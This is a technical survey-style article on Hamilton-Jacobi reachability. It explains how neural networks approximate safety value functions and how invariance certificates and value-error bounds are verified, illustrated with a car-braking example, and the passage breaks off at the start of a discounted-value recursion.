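# Invariance certificates and error bounds for learned Hamilton-Jacobi value functions

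## Safety value functions, learned approximations and safety filters

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis is a method in control theory for finding the states from which a machine can still avoid an accident. It produces a function that assigns every state a number, which is zero or positive if some way of steering avoids the accident and negative if none does. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, list aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and robot motion planning among its applications. The exact calculation takes too much computation once the state has more than about six variables, so researchers train neural networks to approximate the function. Errors in the approximation can cause a state to be marked as safe when the accident is unavoidable. Two kinds of mathematical proof address this problem, one about the region that the network marks as safe and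 the other about the distance between the network and the true function.

### The value function and the largest safe set

A controlled system has a state $x$, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, which changes over time according to $\dot x = f(x,u,d)$. The designer chooses the control $u$ at each moment, within fixed limits. The disturbance $d$ represents effects the designer cannot influence, such as wind or another driver's actions, and the analysis treats it as an adversary. Many problems have no disturbance, and the equation is then $\dot x = f(x,u)$.

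A car driving towards a wall is a simple example. Its state is the gap $p$ to the wall and the closing speed $v$, which is positive while the gap shrinks. The driver chooses an acceleration $u$ between $-1$ and $1$, in units where the hardest braking has magnitude 1. The dynamics are $\dot p = -v$ and $\dot v = u$, and the constraint is $p \ge 0$.

The safety margin $g$ is a function of the state that is zero or positive exactly where the constraint holds. Designers usually take a signed distance to the forbidden region, and for the car $g = p$. The margin describes only the present moment. A car one metre from the wall at motorway speed has a positive margin and no future. The optimal value function $V^*$ repairs this by looking ahead:

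$$V^*(x) = \sup_{u(\cdot)} \; \inf_{\tau \ge 0} \; g(x(\tau)).$$

The value $V^*(x)$ is the largest that any control can make the smallest margin along a trajectory from $x$. If there is a disturbance, the value is calculated for the worst disturbance response to the control. The largest safe set $K^*$ contains all states from which some control keeps the constraint satisfied forever, and it is the set where $V^* \ge 0$.

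For the car, a short argument gives $V^*$ exactly. Suppose first that $v > 0$. Whatever the driver does, the speed falls by at most 1 per unit of time, so after a time $\tau$ the car has covered at least $v\tau - \tau^2/2$. At $\tau = v$ that distance equals $v^2/2$, and therefore no control can keep the smallest gap above $p - v^2/2$. Full braking achieves exactly this figure: the car stops at time $v$, and the driver then holds it still. Suppose instead that $v \le 0$. The gap is constant or growing, the driver can leave it so by choosing $u = 0$, and the worst moment is the present one. Hence

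$$V^*(p,v) = \begin{cases} p - \tfrac{1}{2}v^2 & \text{if } v > 0,\\ p & \text{if } v \le 0.\end{cases}$$

The largest safe set contains all states with $p \ge 0$ when the car stands still or backs away, and all states with $p \ge v^2/2$ when it approaches, where the edge is a parabola. At speed 2 the car needs a gap of 2, and at speed 4 it needs 8. The states between the parabola and the wall satisfy the constraint now but will certainly break it later.

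The value function depends on two conventions, the sign that denotes safety and the choice of $g$. Zero or positive values are safe in the text above, whereas *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) counts zero or negative values as safe; multiplying by $-1$ converts one convention into the other. Any $g$ with the right sign can be used. Replacing $g = p$ by $g = 10p$ multiplies $V^*$ by ten without changing $K^*$, so the magnitude of $V^*(x)$ is meaningful only relative to the chosen $g$.

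States with a value of exactly zero need care once there is a disturbance. Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026), in *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, corrected the standard theorems about these states for games of finite length. In their version, touching the edge of the obstacle counts as failure, and the controller wins from exactly the states with strictly positive value. This result requires the velocities available to the disturbance at each state and control to form a convex set. In their counterexample, the disturbance can push only fully left or fully right, and the controller escapes from a state whose value is zero. They add that practitioners should not need to worry much about this. A strictly positive value is safe whether or not touching the edge counts as failure, and the car has no disturbance.

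### The equation behind the value function

Trying every control from every state is hopeless in general. The usual route goes through a differential equation. Fix an end time $T$ and let $V(x,t)$ be the best achievable value of the smallest margin between $t$ and $T$. This finite-horizon function satisfies

$$\min\Big\{ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_{u}\min_{d}\, \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d),\;\; g(x) - V(x,t) \Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = g(x).$$

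The product $\nabla V \cdot f$ is the rate at which the value changes because the state moves. The control maximizes this rate and the disturbance minimizes it, which gives the Hamiltonian, $\max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f$. The term $\partial V/\partial t$ is the rate at which the value changes at a fixed state as the remaining time shrinks and the margin has less time to fall. The sum of the Hamiltonian and this term is the rate of change of $V$ along a trajectory on which the control and the disturbance both act optimally. The second entry, $g - V$, is never negative, because the smallest margin from now on is at most the current margin.

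Because the minimum is zero, neither entry is negative and at least one is zero. If the worst moment is still ahead, $V$ is smaller than $g$, so the first entry must be zero and $V$ stays constant as the system moves towards that moment. If the worst moment is now, $V = g$ and $V$ may rise afterwards. The end condition sets $V = g$ when no time is left, since only the present margin remains.

This holds for the car. Let $s = T - t$ be the time remaining. A car with $v \ge s$ cannot stop before the horizon ends, and full braking gives $V = p - vs + s^2/2$. Here $\partial V/\partial t = v - s$ and the Hamiltonian is $-v + s$, so they cancel. For $0 < v < s$ the value is $p - v^2/2$, the time derivative is zero, and the Hamiltonian is $-v + v = 0$. For $v \le 0$ the value is $p$, so $g - V$ is zero and the Hamiltonian is $-v \ge 0$. As $T$ grows, the first case applies only at ever higher speeds,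 and the other two cases give $V^*$.

Sources write the equation in slightly different ways. Some count the time remaining instead of the time elapsed, which flips the sign of the time derivative. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) uses $\partial V/\partial t + \min\{0, \max_u \min_d \nabla V \cdot f\} = 0$ with the same end condition. When the dynamics do not change with time, both forms have the same solution, but a function that solves neither can have a different residual in each.

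The car's value function has a gradient everywhere, but most value functions do not. Suppose a car is heading straight for a post in the middle of the road. On the centre line, passing on the left and passing on the right are equally good, but on each side of the line a different choice is better, so the value function has a crease along the line and no gradient there. Requiring the equation to hold only where the gradient exists would allow false solutions, so mathematicians interpret it in the viscosity sense. At a crease, any smooth function that touches $V$ from above must make the left side zero or positive when its derivatives are used in place of those of $V$, and any smooth function that touches from below must make it zero or negative. The value function is the only function that passes this test everywhere and meets the end condition. Over a finite horizon, a bounded margin with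 bounded slope guarantees that $V$ has bounded slope too, so its creases occupy no volume, but the infinite-horizon $V^*$ can even have jumps.

### From grids to neural networks

The classical solver stores $V$ at the nodes of a grid, estimates gradients from neighbouring nodes and steps backwards from $T$. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did this for a simplified car on a race track, with five state variables and a grid of 122 by 82 by 72 by 13 by 17 nodes, or about 159 million in total. Two more variables at 50 nodes each would raise the count to roughly 400 billion, and a finer grid also requires shorter time steps. The researchers put the practical limit on standard hardware at six variables, and they had no exact solution for comparison when they studied a racing car with seven.

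*DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) replaced the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns a value. The true values are unknown, so the network is trained on the equation instead. At randomly drawn states and times, training computes the residual, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the equation, and adjusts the network to shrink it. A second term in the loss penalises departure from $g$ at the end time. Without it, the network could converge to a constant function, which satisfies the equation as long as the constant lies below $g$. Training begins at $T$ and gradually extends the time window backwards, so that the known end values spread to earlier times. Bansal and Tomlin built the network from sine functions because the residual contains gradients. The more common piecewise linear networks have gradients that jump from one constant to the next,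 and they fitted the value function poorly. The method was applied to problems with nine and ten state variables, well more than a grid can handle.

Training produces a learned function $W$, and the states where $W$ is zero or positive form its claimed region. A low training loss is weak evidence that either is correct, because the loss is an average over samples and can be small even when a few states have large errors. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025) found learned functions that were far from the true one despite an apparently low loss. A residual measured at one state also places no limit on the residual at a neighboring state unless something is known about how fast the residual can change.

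This gets much worse in higher dimensions. If an error is confined to a box one tenth as wide as the domain in every direction, then in two dimensions the box fills 1% of the domain, and about ten thousand of a million uniform samples will land in it. In ten dimensions the box fills one part in ten billion of the domain, and a million samples will almost certainly all miss it.

Deliberate searching works better than random sampling, but it can also miss violations. Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026), in *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, point out that gradient-based searches explore only the neighbourhood of their starting points and may find no violation while unsafe states remain. Statistical tests quantify the risk that remains. Wang and colleagues simulated the seven-variable racing car from a million random starting states for two seconds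 each, and could then conclude with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ that at most one per cent of the tested region was unsafe. This is strong evidence that a typical state is safe, but it doesn't establish whether any particular state is.

A formal verifier searches a continuous domain of states for a counterexample, a state where a given condition on the network fails. The search covers every state in the domain, so if it finishes without finding a counterexample, this proves that the condition holds throughout the domain.

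Solanki and colleagues use a solver for formulas over the real numbers, which can handle sines and exponentials. Yang and colleagues use mixed-integer linear programming, an optimisation method suited to piecewise linear networks. Both methods feed counterexamples back into training and repeat the loop until the verifier finds none. Verification is slow. Yang and colleagues needed more than two hours to verify a fairly small network for a system with four state variables. The proof also covers only the chosen condition, and only within the verified domain, the bounded region that the verifier searched.

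### Safety filters and the two guarantees

At runtime, such a function is used mainly in a safety filter, which sits between a controller and the machine, passes actions it classifies as safe, and replaces the others. The controller can be anything, including a learned one that nobody understands. Filters are necessary because, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes, an action that breaks no constraint today can lead to states from which failure is unavoidable. The car at gap 2 and speed 2 has a margin of 2 and a value of exactly 0. If the driver coasts for a tenth of a time unit, the margin is still 1.8, but the value falls to $-0.2$ and a crash becomes unavoidable.

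Wang and colleagues divide a filter into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback that takes over, and a rule for switching between them. The exact $V^*$ provides all three. The filter does not override the driver while $V^*$ is positive. When $V^*$ reaches zero, the filter applies the greedy control, the action that makes $V^*$ rise fastest or fall slowest, which for an approaching car means full braking. Other designs use a fixed backup policy as the fallback. Clement and colleagues, whose controller acts at discrete time steps, compute the next state first and switch to the backup policy if that state would be outside the claimed region.

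When a learned $W$ replaces $V^*$, its errors carry over to the filter, and some are much more harmful than others. Suppose a network has learned $p - v^2/4$ for an approaching car, which halves the true stopping distance. If the driver holds a speed of 2, the filter does not intervene until the gap is down to 1. It then brakes as hard as it can, but the car still hits the wall at a speed of about 1.4. If the network had instead learned $p - v^2$, which doubles the stopping distance, the filter would have intervened at a gap of 4. Full braking makes this function rise, so the filter would release the brake at once and apply it again whenever the driver's coasting brought the value back to zero. On average, the car would slow at half the full braking rate and come to rest just as it reached the wall, without violating the constraint. The only loss would be that the driver had to slow down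 earlier than necessary.

A formal proof about the learned function $W$ can establish an invariance certificate or a value-error bound. An invariance certificate is a learned function with a proof that every state in its claimed region satisfies the constraint and that some admissible control, or a named backup policy, can keep the system in that region forever. A value-error bound is a proved number $\varepsilon$ such that the learned function differs from a named true value function by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state in a stated domain.

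## Proving that a learned safe region is invariant

An invariance certificate guarantees safety for all future time, but proving it only requires checking one step. If every state marked as safe satisfies the constraint and leads to another state marked as safe, then by induction a system that starts in a marked state always satisfies the constraint.

### The two conditions

Suppose that a controller acts at fixed intervals and follows a fixed policy $\pi$. Write $f_\pi(x)$ for the state one step after $x$. The learned function $W$ is an invariance certificate for $\pi$ when two implications hold at every state:

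$$W(x) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; g(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{(constraint satisfaction)},$$
$$W(x) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; W(f_\pi(x)) \ge 0 \quad \text{(invariance)}.$$

Yang and colleagues verify exactly this pair, written with the opposite sign.

Such a region can be proved safe by induction. For any state $x_0$ with $W(x_0) \ge 0$, invariance implies $W(x_1) \ge 0$ at the next state, and by induction $W(x_t) \ge 0$ for all $t$. Constraint satisfaction then implies $g(x_t) \ge 0$ for all $t$. The policy therefore keeps the constraint satisfied forever from $x_0$, so $x_0$ belongs to the largest safe set $K^*$. Hence the whole claimed region lies inside $K^*$. The argument also works if the control is free, with the invariance condition weakened to require only that some control $u$ satisfies $W(f(x,u)) \ge 0$ for each $x$ in the region.

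A valid certificate is therefore conservative, in that it can leave out safe states but can't include one from which failure is unavoidable. Establishing this doesn't require knowing $V^*$ or $K^*$. However, a function that is negative everywhere also passes, with an empty claimed region, so the size of the region must be assessed separately.

Yang and colleagues call the two conditions both necessary and sufficient for a region from which the policy stays safe. Safety depends only on sufficiency, and the necessity claim is too strong under their own definition. For example, braking at half strength is safe from every state where the car's speed is between 2 and 3 and the gap is at least $v^2$, but the car leaves this set once its speed drops below 2. A failed invariance check therefore shows that the region is not invariant, but every state in it may still be safe. The set of all states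 from which the policy stays safe, where $V^\pi \ge 0$, does satisfy both conditions.

Both implications depend only on the sign of $W$. The functions $W$ and $100W$ have the same sign everywhere, so they certify the same region, and so does any other function with that sign pattern. An equation is much more restrictive. The policy value function satisfies

$$V^\pi(x) = \min\{\, g(x),\; V^\pi(f_\pi(x)) \,\},$$

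because the smallest margin from now on is either the present margin or the smallest one from the next step onwards. At a state where the worst moment is now and the margin is 1, the function $100V^\pi$ has the value 100, while the right-hand side gives 1. The residual is 99, and the certificate is as good as before.

### The boundary test in continuous time

Continuous time has no next state, so the invariance condition must constrain velocities. Nagumo showed in 1942 that a trajectory stays inside a closed region if its velocity never points outwards at the edge. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) states the theorem with the tangent cone, which contains the directions that point from a state into the region or along its edge. At an interior state the cone contains every direction, so the condition only needs checking at the edge.

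If the velocity is merely continuous, the theorem guarantees that at least one trajectory stays in the region. *The method of characteristics revisited. A viability approach* gives this form of the theorem. If the velocity is Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two states, every trajectory stays, as *A structure theorem for shape functions defined on submanifolds* (2016) explains. Without the Lipschitz condition, a trajectory can leave a region that passes the edge test. For example, if the velocity on a line is $2\sqrt{|x|}$, the region $x \le 0$ passes because the velocity at 0 is zero. One trajectory from 0 stays at 0 forever, but another follows $x = t^2$ out of the region.

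When the control can be chosen freely, the viability theorem is used instead of Nagumo's theorem. It requires the velocities available at each state to form a closed, bounded and convex set that varies continuously with the state, and to grow at most linearly with it. Under these conditions, every state in the region has a trajectory that starts there and stays in the region forever if and only if, at every state in the region, some available velocity lies in the tangent cone. The car meets these requirements because its velocities at a given state are $(-v, u)$ with $u$ between $-1$ and $1$. The theorem therefore also covers a driver who switches abruptly between full braking and none. Nagumo's theorem does not directly apply to this driver because the switching makes the state's velocity discontinuous.

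Now let $W$ be continuously differentiable with a nonzero gradient wherever $W = 0$. The claimed region then has a smooth edge, and a velocity points inwards or along the edge exactly when $W$ does not fall in that direction. The invariance condition becomes

$$\max_u \nabla W(x) \cdot f(x,u) \ge 0 \quad \text{at every state with } W(x) = 0.$$

For the car, take $W = p - v^2$ when $v > 0$ and $W = p$ when $v \le 0$. The two pieces meet at $v = 0$ with the same gradient, and the gradient is never zero. Constraint satisfaction is immediate, because $W \ge 0$ implies $p \ge 0$ in both pieces. On the part of the edge where $v > 0$,

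$$\nabla W \cdot f = 1\cdot(-v) + (-2v)\cdot u = -v(1 + 2u),$$

which is zero or positive for every $u \le -\tfrac12$. On the part where $v \le 0$, the rate is $-v$, which is never negative. The region is control-invariant and lies inside $K^*$, as a direct comparison confirms: a gap of at least $v^2$ is also a gap of at least $v^2/2$. Braking at half strength holds $W$ exactly constant while the car approaches, and $p - v^2$ is in fact the exact value function of that policy.

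The same calculation for $p - cv^2$ gives a best achievable rate of $(2c-1)v$ at the edge, so the function passes exactly when $c$ is at least one half. The function $p - v^2/4$, which assumes half the true stopping distance, fails because at speed 2 and gap 1, a point on its edge, it falls at a rate of 1 even under full braking.

Both regularity conditions on $W$ matter. Cubing the bad guess gives $W = (p - v^2/4)^3$ for an approaching car. The claimed region is still the same unsafe region, but the gradient is now zero along its edge, so $\nabla W \cdot f = 0$ there for every control. The inequality therefore holds even though the car is about to crash, and a verifier that tests only the inequality would accept this function.

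Kinks cause a similar failure, and networks built from ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input, have many of them. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give the example $W = 1 - |x_1| - |x_2|$, whose claimed region is a diamond, with dynamics $\dot x_1 = x_1 + u$ and $\dot x_2 = -x_1 + 5x_2$ and no limit on the control. Wherever the gradient exists, a strong enough push keeps $W$ from falling. Near the top corner, the push must go left on the right side and right on the left side. At the corner itself, $x_2$ grows at a rate of 5 regardless of the control. Every trajectory that starts in the diamond with $x_2$ above 0.2 eventually leaves it. A test that skips the corners would therefore wrongly certify the diamond as invariant, even though they make up a negligible part of its edge.

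The soundness proof in discrete time doesn't use a gradient, so it holds even if $W$ has kinks or is discontinuous. But a region that is invariant in continuous time may not be invariant in a discrete model. Suppose each step lasts $\Delta = 0.1$ and the gap shrinks by $v\Delta$ per step whatever the driver does, as in Yang and colleagues' discretisation of their simplest task. A car with speed 0.05 and gap 0.0025 is on the edge of the region $p \ge v^2$. One step later its gap is $-0.0025$, which is outside the region.

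The certificate works once it includes the distance covered in one step. Let $W = p - v^2 - v\Delta$ for an approaching car. At speeds of $\Delta$ or more, the policy brakes fully, and each step raises $W$ by $v\Delta$. At lower speeds, it brakes just hard enough to stop in one step, and if $W \ge 0$ before that step, the car stops with a gap of at least $v^2$. This discrete proof establishes the constraint only at the sampled times, so the motion between them needs a separate argument.

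### From a trained network to a verified one

Yang and colleagues start from a fixed policy, in most of their tasks a linear control law with limits, and train a network to approximate its value function. Repeatedly inserting an estimate into the equation for $V^\pi$ need not converge, so they train on a discounted version,

$$W(x) = (1-\gamma)\,g(x) + \gamma \min\{\, g(x),\; W(f_\pi(x)) \,\},$$

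with $\gamma = 0.9$. This has a unique solution to which the iteration converges, but the solution marks too many states as safe. A state with margin 1 whose successor has the value $-0.1$ receives $0.1 - 0.09 = 0.01$, so it counts as safe although the policy will violate the constraint from the successor. Even perfect training would therefore leave an invalid region, and ordinary approximation errors make it worse.

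The second stage searches for counterexamples, starting at random states in the claimed region and following gradients towards a smaller margin or a smaller $W$ at the next state. Near the edge, a plain gradient search gets stuck because the direction that lowers $W$ at the next state is almost the same as the direction out of the region. Yang and colleagues rotate the search direction to run along the edge, where most violations are.

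Retraining then lowers $W$ at states that violate the constraint. If a state in the region has a successor outside it, retraining raises $W$ at the successor relative to $W$ at the state. These corrections tend to shrink the region, sometimes until it is empty, so another term in the loss raises $W$ at states that satisfy the constraint and enter the claimed region in one step. A valid region stays valid when such a state is added.

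Once the search has found nothing for a while, the verifier takes over. It solves two feasibility problems over a box $B$ of states:

- find $x$ in $B$ with $W(x) \ge 0$ and $g(x) \le 0$;
- find $x$ in $B$ with $W(x) \ge 0$ and $W(f_\pi(x)) \le 0$.

A solution to either joins the training data, and the search resumes until neither has one.

Mixed-integer programming can solve these problems exactly because a ReLU unit is linear in each of its two modes, on and off, and one binary variable records the mode. Fixing all the binary variables makes the network a linear function and the problem a linear program, so the solver branches over modes and discards the combinations that bounds rule out. The value networks have two hidden layers of 32 units. The invariance problem contains the value network twice, once for the present state and once for the successor, and often a network for the dynamics,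 for a total of up to 192 units.

The number of on-off patterns largely determines the running time. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty during the initial training that pushes neighbouring states towards the same pattern. On a task with a steered vehicle and an obstacle, the final proof took 11.6 seconds with the penalty and 2,597.5 seconds without it.

The inequalities in the second half of each problem should be strict, since a margin of exactly zero is allowed. The solver cannot handle strict inequalities, so the method tests the slightly stronger version above. The verifier can therefore reject a valid certificate but not accept an invalid one. Yang and colleagues consider the affected cases rare, and a slightly smaller region usually avoids them. Still, the exact $V^\pi$ generally fails the stronger test. If $V^\pi(x) = 0$ and the worst moment lies ahead, then $V^\pi$ is also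 zero at the successor, and the solver reports a counterexample. A region passes only if the policy moves every state on its edge strictly inside, so it would fail if, for example, a car stood still on the edge.

The method produced verified networks for all nine tasks in its accompanying benchmark. For seven of them, the proof applies to a learned model of the dynamics, the constraint, or both.

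| Task | State variables | Replaced by a learned model | Verifier runs | Final proof (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | nothing | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pendulum | 2 | dynamics | 1 | 3.9 |
| Unicycle | 3 | dynamics and constraint | 1 | 11.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | nothing | 4 | 1.4 |
| Quadrotor | 4 | dynamics | 1 | 2.9 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | dynamics | 1 | 171.5 |
| Point mass | 4 | dynamics and constraint | 4 | 48.2 |
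| Robot dog | 5 | dynamics and constraint | 2 | 311.9 |
| Robot arm | 6 | constraint | 15 | 5.5 |

For each task, every verifier run except the last found counterexamples that the search had missed. Verification failed in 21 of the 30 runs, and 14 of those failures were on the robot arm.

Yang and colleagues also examined a learned value function that other researchers had used, without verification, as a safety filter on a real robot dog. They found a starting state that this network marked as safe but from which the policy violated the constraint. The network's value went from safe to unsafe along the trajectory, so its safe region was not invariant. Their verified network marked every state on that trajectory as unsafe.

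Yang and colleagues write that the two conditions make the claimed region valid but don't make the network an exact solution of the equation for $V^\pi$. An exact solution always satisfies both conditions, since a minimum can be zero or positive only if both of its entries are, but many other functions satisfy them too. They chose not to verify the equation because they consider exact verification "almost impossible" for a network with approximation errors. This is a sound reason not to verify exact equality, which fails if the two sides differ by a billionth at one state, while the sign conditions tolerate any error that doesn't move the value at a state or its successor to the wrong side of zero. But a verifier can still check that the residual stays below some positive number, because that is also an inequality.

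### The assumptions behind the proof

For the seven tasks with a learned model, the proof holds exactly for the model but doesn't account for the modelling error. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch with real robots but argue that the benchmark is still valid, since the learned model can be treated as the system under study. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms but not for operating a machine. Clement and colleagues, who build on this method, state explicitly that their safety guarantee assumes the learned closed-loop dynamics equal the true ones throughout the claimed region.

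They also suggest a remedy, a margin based on the Lipschitz constant of $W$. Suppose that the true next state always lies within $\eta$ of the predicted one, $\hat f_\pi(x)$, and that $W$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. It is then enough to verify

$$W(x) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; W(\hat f_\pi(x)) \ge L\eta,$$

because the value at the true successor can be lower by at most $L\eta$. For $p - v^2$ at speeds up to 4, $L$ is about 8.1, so a prediction error of 0.01 requires a margin of about 0.08. The difficulty is $\eta$, which has to hold at every state of the claimed region. An average error on test data does not provide it.

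The proof also applies to only one policy. If that policy brakes at only 0.4 of full strength, $p - v^2$ decreases at a rate of $0.2v$ on the region's edge, and the verifier will reject a region that a policy that brakes harder could stay in forever. Zhang and colleagues make this objection to methods that verify a barrier function through one nominal policy.

Leaving the control free is harder in discrete time, because the verifier must show that for every state there exists a suitable control, and a single feasibility problem cannot express this. In continuous time, if the control enters the dynamics linearly and has simple limits, the best control sits at one of the limits and the maximum has a formula. For the car it is

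$$\max_u \nabla W \cdot f = -v\,\frac{\partial W}{\partial p} + \left|\frac{\partial W}{\partial v}\right|.$$

A fixed policy has a practical advantage, however, because the proof comes with a backup policy known to keep the state in the region.

A more serious problem arises at the edge of the verified domain. The soundness proof applies the invariance condition again at each new state, so the verifier must have checked the condition there. Yang and colleagues define the conditions over the whole state space, which they take to be a box. Their feasibility problem requires the present state to lie in the box but does not require this of the successor. If the successor lies outside, the check establishes only that $W$ is nonnegative there. The verifier has not checked whether the constraint holds at that state or what happens next.

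The car example shows how this can go wrong. With a pit behind the car, the gap must stay between 0 and 12. Suppose we verify the corrected function $W = p - v^2 - v\Delta$, with $W = p$ when the car is reversing, over gaps from 0 to 10 and speeds from $-3$ to 4. The policy applies no control when the car is reversing. Every state in the box with $W \ge 0$ satisfies the constraint, and $W$ is zero or positive at every successor, so neither feasibility problem (with strict inequalities) yields a counterexample. Yet the claimed region includes a car at gap 10 reversing at speed 3, which needs a distance of at least 4.5 to stop and has only 2, so it will fall into the pit whatever the driver does.

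Sometimes the constraint itself keeps the state in the box, by confining every variable well inside it. In the unicycle task it doesn't, because the state includes the obstacle's position relative to the vehicle and the constraint only sets a minimum distance. Driving far enough away from the obstacle therefore takes the state out of the box. With a single obstacle this is harmless in reality, but the proof doesn't cover it. Clement and colleagues assume that the state stays in the domain, since they define the closed-loop dynamics as a map from the domain into itself. For a physical system, somebody still has to check that assumption.

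Researchers who verify Lyapunov functions have dealt with the same problem. A Lyapunov function decreases along every trajectory, which proves that the system settles at a resting point. The certified region is the set of states where the function is below some threshold. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) notes that verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept only boxes as input. The region therefore has to be the part of the box where the function is below the threshold.

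One common choice of threshold is the smallest value of the function on the surface of the box. This works in continuous time because a trajectory would have to cross the surface to leave the box, and the function would have to rise along the way. *Actor-Critic Physics-informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (2024) explicitly verifies a condition of this kind, requiring the function to exceed the threshold everywhere on the surface. In discrete time, a state can jump over the surface. *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023) describes a state that lands outside the box, where the function is lower, as required, but nothing was verified. On the next step, the function may rise above the threshold.

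To guarantee that the certified region is invariant, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, require every state in the box either to lie outside the region or to have a successor that is in the box and has a lower function value. They point out that earlier discrete-time work lacked this condition and did not guarantee that its certified regions were invariant. The condition can also allow a larger certified region, because the region no longer has to stay clear of the box's boundary. In one example with two state variables, it certifies a whole square of area 4, while the older threshold certifies only the disc inside it.

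For a Hamilton-Jacobi certificate, the corresponding condition is

$$x \in B,\; W(x) \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; W(f_\pi(x)) \ge 0 \;\text{ and }\; f_\pi(x) \in B.$$

The additional part takes little computation. The verifier already computes the successor, so for each face of the box it only has to check whether any claimed state has a successor beyond that face. This problem contains the value network once instead of twice. In the example with the pit, the check would fail immediately for the car reversing at gap 10, and retraining would have to remove such states from the claimed region.

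## Which value function counts as the true one

A value-error bound refers to a particular function, and "the true value function" can mean several. Suppose a network has learned exactly $W = p - v^2$ for an approaching car. This is the value function of the policy that brakes at half strength, so the network's error is zero against that function and $v^2/2$ against $V^* = p - v^2/2$. Over speeds up to 4, the smallest provable $\varepsilon$ is therefore 0 for the half-strength policy's value function and 8 for $V^*$.

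Besides $V^*$ and the policy value $V^\pi$, researchers use finite-horizon values, which cover only a limited time ahead, and discounted values, which give later events less weight. These features can be combined, so a discounted value can be defined for the best control or for a fixed policy.

### The value of a fixed policy

The policy value $V^\pi(x)$ is the smallest margin along the trajectory that $\pi$ produces from $x$. A car that brakes at a fraction $b$ of full strength covers $v^2/(2b)$ before it stops, so its value is $p - v^2/(2b)$. No policy does better than the best control, so $V^\pi \le V^*$ everywhere, and every state where $V^\pi \ge 0$ lies inside $K^*$. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same inclusion holds with an adversarial disturbance.

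*How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (Serlin et al., 2023) proves that $V^\pi$ is a valid safety certificate for any policy, even a poor one. The minimum that defines $V^\pi$ includes the present moment, so $V^\pi(x) \le g(x)$, and any state with $V^\pi \ge 0$ satisfies the constraint. As the system follows the policy, earlier moments drop out of the minimum, so $V^\pi$ never decreases. A trajectory that starts where $V^\pi \ge 0$ therefore stays there. Yang and colleagues give the same argument in discrete time.

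So and colleagues state the theorem for control barrier functions, which must satisfy a stricter condition than the boundary test. At every state in the claimed region, some control must achieve $\nabla W \cdot f \ge -\alpha(W)$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. $W$ may therefore fall quickly while it is large, but only slowly near zero. Since $V^\pi$ never falls under $\pi$, it satisfies this condition for every choice of $\alpha$. Unlike the argument from trajectories, this version uses a gradient, which $V^\pi$ may lack at a crease.

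A poor policy makes the safe region smaller without making it invalid. Braking at a tenth of full strength gives $p - 5v^2$, which requires a gap of 20 at speed 2, compared with a gap of 2 under full braking. A policy that always accelerates towards the wall has an empty safe region.

It is hard to write a valid certificate by hand when the control has limits, as So and colleagues show for a system with the same dynamics as the car. Suppose the rule is that the speed must not exceed $c$ times the gap. A car at the edge of this region has to slow down at a rate of $cv$ to stay inside, which is more than full braking can achieve at speeds above $1/c$. The rule therefore fails for every positive $c$, and with $c = 0$ the car may not approach the wall at all. The policy value avoids this problem because it comes from motions that the car can perform.

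To enlarge the region, So and colleagues use the learned $V^\pi$ in a safety filter, treat the filtered controller as a new policy, and learn that policy's value. For the car, two rounds gave a region that covered almost all of the true one. For a pair of simulated quadcopters, whose original policy flew them in circles without regard to any constraint, two rounds reduced the fraction of unsafe starting states to nearly zero. They did not prove that this procedure converges to $V^*$. The theorem also applies only to the exact $V^\pi$, so a learned approximation still has to be verified.

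### Looking only a limited time ahead

Let $V_s$ be the finite-horizon value with $s$ seconds remaining. A car that is 1.6 from a wall and moving at speed 2 covers 1.5 in one second of full braking, which leaves a gap of 0.1. So $V_1 = 0.1$, and the car counts as safe for one second. But a full stop takes a distance of 2, so $V^* = -0.4$ and the car will hit the wall whatever the driver does. A network with zero error against $V_1$ would still mark this state as safe.

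For a car with $v \ge s$, the difference between the two functions is

$$V_s - V^* = \tfrac12 (v-s)^2,$$

and for slower cars it is zero. A horizon of 4 seconds therefore gives exactly $V^*$ for all speeds up to 4. For a more complicated system, it is usually unclear how long the horizon has to be. If it is too short, the error is always on the dangerous side, because leaving out later moments can only raise the minimum.

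The region where $V_1 \ge 0$ is also not invariant. After half a second of full braking, the car has a gap of 0.725 and a speed of 1.5, and $V_1$ has fallen to $-0.275$. The value for the remaining half second, $V_{0.5}$, is still 0.1. A finite-horizon value thus guarantees safety only until the original horizon ends, and a filter that resets the horizon at every moment loses even that guarantee.

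DeepReach learns this kind of function, and so does the method in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026). That method works backwards from the end time in stages, so it doesn't need discounting to obtain a well-defined solution.

### Giving later events less weight

Reinforcement learning usually has no end time to start from, so nothing rules out the false constant solutions that DeepReach's end condition excludes. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this problem with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. For a system without a disturbance, their recursion is

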